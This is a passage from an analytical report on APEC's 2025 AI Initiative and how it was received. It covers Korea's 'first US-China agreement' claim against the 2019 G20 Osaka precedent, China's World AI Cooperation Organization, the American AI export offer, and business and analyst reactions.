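The Outlook fills several of the gaps in the Initiative. The leaders encouraged members to address data breaches, scams and malicious use. They promised to keep cooperating on cross-border data flows while protecting privacy, and they recognised the importance of intellectual property in developing new technologies. These passages surely apply to AI, but they contain no commitments specific to it. The section on innovation does not cover "safety" in the sense used at Bletchley, and in the statement on jobs the word refers only to safety at work.

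The leaders went further on employment than they had in 2025. They set "high-quality and full employment" as an aim and wrote, "We will protect the rights of workers," but did not say which rights or how. They made the Human Resources Development Working Group responsible for the statement and told officials to report on it in the senior officials' annual report on economic and technical cooperation. Retraining for workers affected by AI now falls under two reporting lines, because the DESG also covers it under the Initiative, and a government could easily report the same training course twice.

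### Funded projects

The 2026 documents record many meetings and statements, but no named project that APEC funded to carry out the Initiative. The ministers in Chengdu said that "APEC projects" on digital infrastructure, security and related subjects had made significant contributions, but they did not name the projects or link them to the Initiative. In Shenzhen the leaders promised to "continue to invest" in infrastructure for new technologies, without giving an amount. Working groups may have run small AI courses or workshops that these texts do not mention.

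The identifiable money and institutions belong to individual members. China presented its own Asia-Pacific centre in Guangzhou, meant to help small firms with AI, at a September meeting of APEC small-business ministers, according to *Cooperation Centre for AI Development of Asia-Pacific Small Businesses Established in Guangzhou* (2026) by the Chinese state broadcaster CRI. The centre fits the Initiative's reference to "similar initiatives" by other members, though that doesn't mean the Initiative led China to set it up.

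Korea's spending raises the same question on a much larger scale. As Seo reported, the science ministry wants to spend 9.4 trillion won on AI in 2027, 84% more than in 2026, including 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation chips. Korea wants the chips to compete with the world's best AI models, and would surely buy them without the Initiative. Its delegate could still list the purchase as progress on AI infrastructure at the next joint meeting of the DESG and TELWG, and the review procedure would not require her to show that the Initiative had made any difference.

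## How governments and analysts received the Initiative

Korea made the strongest claims for the Initiative. On the day it was adopted, the presidential office called it APEC's first joint vision on AI and the first leaders' agreement on AI to include both the United States and China, The Asia Business Daily reported. At his closing press conference, President Lee said he was proud that the summit's documents would "clearly show the path APEC should take", according to Smart City Korea.

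The Initiative was certainly APEC's first joint vision on AI, since the leaders had previously written only one sentence on the subject. The claim about the United States and China is wrong as it stands.

### The Osaka precedent

Both countries belong to the G20, a group of large economies. At the Osaka summit in June 2019, when Trump and Xi were both in office, G20 leaders wrote in their declaration that "we commit to a human-centered approach to AI" (G20, 2019). The G20 Research Group, which tracks G20 leaders' promises, lists this sentence as a commitment. The leaders also welcomed a set of non-binding AI principles, which drew on an OECD recommendation.

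The Osaka text was at least as strong as the Initiative. Neither was binding, but the G20 leaders wrote "commit" where APEC's leaders mostly wrote "encourage", and referred to the "responsible development and use" of AI, which covers developers as well as users. The G20 ministers who attached the principles to their own statement also listed problems AI might cause, including job changes, threats to privacy and security, and new digital divides.

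Korea's claim may hold in a narrower sense. In Osaka, AI took up part of one paragraph in a long declaration, and the principles were in an annex to the ministers' statement. In Gyeongju, the leaders adopted a separate document on AI. The Bletchley Declaration was also a separate AI document that both powers accepted, but it was issued in the name of countries attending a safety summit. The Initiative is therefore probably the first separate AI text that a regular leaders' summit adopted with American and Chinese support, though this is a modest distinction, especially since Trump had already gone home.

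Other writers repeated the claim in different forms. *APEC leaders jointly agree on AI vision* (Yang and Sarmiento, 2025), published in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, accurately called the text the first leader-level consensus on AI "within APEC". *How South Korea advanced its trade and technology agenda* (Orta, 2025), published by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, called it "the first documented agreement endorsed by both the United States and China", but both countries had already endorsed AI agreements at Osaka and Bletchley.

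### China's proposal for a world AI organisation

China Daily's coverage was favourable, but little of it was about the Initiative's contents. Yang and Sarmiento quoted Nitin Mittal, who leads global AI work at the consultancy Deloitte, as predicting that Asia would "lead the world" in AI. Mittal was speaking at the APEC CEO Summit, which ended the day before the leaders adopted the text. Two of the Korean experts in the article talked mainly about opportunities for Chinese and South Korean businesses to work together.

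Xi (2025) did not mention the Initiative in his speech to the leaders on 1 November. He praised Korea's framework on demographic change by name, but on AI he promoted a Chinese plan, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). He hoped it would provide "public goods on AI" by getting countries to cooperate on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. He also offered to work with APEC members on AI literacy and on narrowing the digital divide, which fits the Initiative's goal on skills.

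Premier Li Qiang had already announced the proposal for a global AI body in July 2025 and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters, according to Fudan University. Reuters' *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at APEC* (2025) reported that Xi had not commented on the proposal before the APEC meeting in Gyeongju, and it presented his speech there as a counter to the United States. Bahrain's Gulf Daily News quoted Li Xing, a professor at the Guangdong Institute for International Strategies, as saying that China was "clearly taking advantage of Trump's absence" to reach countries worried about American retreat.

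No country had formally announced that it would join the World AI Cooperation Organization until 16 July 2026, when 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories included Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela and ten African countries. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also names Russia and Indonesia, so at least three APEC members, including China, have signed.

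UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative Xi launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He added that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that every nation needed "a seat at the table". Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI.

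By November 2026 WAICO had 38 founding members. On 9 November Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said that China had been the first to ratify the agreement and would keep working to bring the organisation into operation, so it was apparently not yet fully running. He said it would focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries (Cao and Sun, 2026, *Foreign Ministry: More Countries Welcome to Join the World AI Cooperation Organization*). WAICO's aims therefore overlap with the Initiative's, but WAICO is based on a treaty and will have a permanent headquarters.

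George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, said WAICO could be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led framework for cooperation on AI supply chains. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) names Japan, Australia and the Philippines, all APEC members, among the countries that have signed up to Pax Silica. Some APEC members have joined the American-led group and others the Chinese one, while the Initiative still covers them all.

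### The American offer

The United States had set out its position in Incheon on 5 August 2025, the day after the digital and AI ministers issued their statement. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had come to promote American AI. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, Kratsios (2025) said the government was preparing export packages that would combine chips, servers, cloud services, AI models, security systems and applications for fields such as education and farming.

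The packages would come with government finance where needed, including loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and insurance against political risk. Kratsios also tried to reassure governments nervous about depending on a foreign supplier. He promised "AI sovereignty, data privacy, and technical customization", and said the United States would support open-weight models, which customers can run on their own machines.

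On regulation, he told APEC members they could follow "the European model of fear and overregulation" and fall behind, or "take our offered handshake and make a deal". He said progress came from political freedom, sovereignty and cooperation, "not global governance and technocratic control".

At the same event, China's vice minister of industry and information technology instead called for openness, inclusive development and global governance of AI, according to *China calls for multilateral AI cooperation, contrasting US export pitch at APEC* (Yoo, 2025). China had published an AI governance plan centred on the United Nations a few days after the United States released its AI Action Plan in July.

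Kratsios did not mention the Initiative in his prepared remarks, although officials had discussed it in the same city a week earlier. He and Xi both used APEC's meetings to promote their own governments' programmes.

American officials were blunter at the United Nations. Kratsios told a Security Council session in September 2025 that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to impose global governance on AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. In another UN statement that year, the United States called efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive", but said it was ready "to engage with countries to foster innovation".

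Kratsios also called existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future, an "ideological fixation". *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports the remark and notes that the AI Action Plan lists countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies as a key policy action.

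These statements make it more likely, though not certain, that American negotiators wanted "governance" and "risk" kept out of the Initiative.

### Why both powers could accept the text

Neither government appears to have explained publicly why it agreed to the Initiative, so their reasons have to be inferred from their other statements at the time.

The Initiative suited American exporters, because more AI adoption and more data centres would increase demand for American chips and cloud services. It also suited the US administration well, which wanted to cooperate on innovation without accepting restrictions. The leaders created no international regulator, and they acknowledged members' "different approaches" to AI policy, which is close to the American argument about national sovereignty.

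China could also use the text, since it had been offering AI training to developing countries and the leaders endorsed training and wider access. They did not tell members whose technology to buy, so Chinese companies could compete for the same data centres. Beijing would probably not have accepted a sentence restricting suppliers that Washington distrusts, and Washington would not have accepted an endorsement of WAICO.

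Some of the wording is vague enough for China and the United States to each interpret it as they like. The leaders promised to complement the work of "appropriate specialized international organizations" but didn't name any. China could count WAICO among them, while the United States could reply that WAICO is not appropriate. The term "secure" AI is also vague, since each country can say its own systems are the secure ones.

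China seems to have given up more. At Incheon it had called for global governance, but the Initiative does not include the word "governance". China may not have minded much, because it was already setting up an organisation where it could pursue common rules, and it was about to chair APEC. The truce that Trump and Xi reached two days before the Initiative was adopted may also have made both sides reluctant to argue over a non-binding document, though officials had probably settled much of the wording by then.

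The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the two countries' views on governing AI had moved closer. A more informative development came after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI development and governance, as Ng and Chan reported. The Trump administration was evidently willing to discuss governance with China directly, while still opposing attempts by international bodies to impose it.

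### Business reactions

Lee presented the Initiative to business before APEC's leaders adopted it. Financial News' *Lee Proposes 'AI Initiative'* (2025) reports that on 29 October he told the APEC CEO Summit, which more than 1,700 business leaders attended, that AI was now at the core of sustainable development.

ABAC does not appear to have published a separate assessment of the final text. It got less than it had asked for, but the leaders called for APEC's groups to partner with it in carrying out the Initiative.

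The National Center for APEC, an American business group, briefly welcomed the Initiative, calling it a "multi-year plan to coordinate APEC work on AI" and listing its three goals without criticism or comment on safety. It also drew attention to smaller measures with a more obvious use for companies, such as an ABAC-led centre of excellence for paperless trade, which ministers had endorsed. Reducing border paperwork would probably help exporters more than a statement about AI ecosystems.

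The biggest AI deal around the summit was private, and the companies did not need the Initiative to make it. Orta reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, pledged more than 260,000 GPUs to Korean companies including Samsung Electronics, Hyundai Motor Group and SK Group. That is over fourteen times the 18,000 that Korea had told APEC officials it planned to secure by the end of 2026.

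### Scarce independent assessments

Few independent analysts wrote about the Initiative. Most coverage of the summit was about trade, Trump's early departure and his truce with Xi. *APEC summit adopts declarations on AI and demographic change* (Hairsine, 2025), published by the German broadcaster DW, covered the Initiative in a sentence or two despite its headline. Gulf Daily News remarked that there was "no mention of AI regulations" but did not elaborate. The scholars it quoted discussed the trading system and China's influence.

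Some coverage also overstated what the leaders had agreed to. Manila Bulletin reported that they had endorsed the Initiative to advance cooperation on AI governance, among other things.

Orta's article for the Atlantic Council is the fullest assessment. She valued the Initiative mainly as a success for Korean diplomacy, because Seoul had brought two rivals together while international cooperation on AI rules was still "nascent". She linked it to earlier meetings where Korea had promoted a balance between AI's risks and rewards, including the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 and a summit on military AI that September. But the leaders in Gyeongju wrote almost entirely about the rewards, so the comparison is less flattering than she suggests.

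Orta noticed that the leaders had avoided regulation. She contrasted the Initiative with the European Union's AI Act and with declarations on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI by the G7, a group of rich democracies. The AI Act is a poor comparison because it is binding law and APEC does not make law. The G7 declarations are a better one, although the G7 did not need China's consent. Orta did not call the omission a failure or discuss how APEC would carry out the Initiative. She thought the harder task after the summit was implementing the trade and technology deals between the United States and South Korea.

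Two scholars in Seoul wanted measures that the Initiative does not include, though neither was commenting on its text. Before the adoption, Leif-Eric Easley of Ewha Womans University told Fortune (2025) that APEC should be "more than a venue for a trade war truce" and that its members should coordinate standards for digital innovation, among other things. Choi Pil-soo of Sejong University told Yang and Sarmiento that competition between countries made it easy to neglect AI governance, and urged governments to create a mechanism to control excessive competition. He also advised caution about letting AI replace human labour and judgment. The leaders set no standards and no limits on competition, and if their call for investment works, it could well intensify the competition that worried Choi.

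AI safety organisations do not appear to have published a detailed assessment of the Initiative, even though its contrast with Bletchley was an obvious point to criticise. Perhaps this is because the leaders created no rules to enforce and no budget to dispute.
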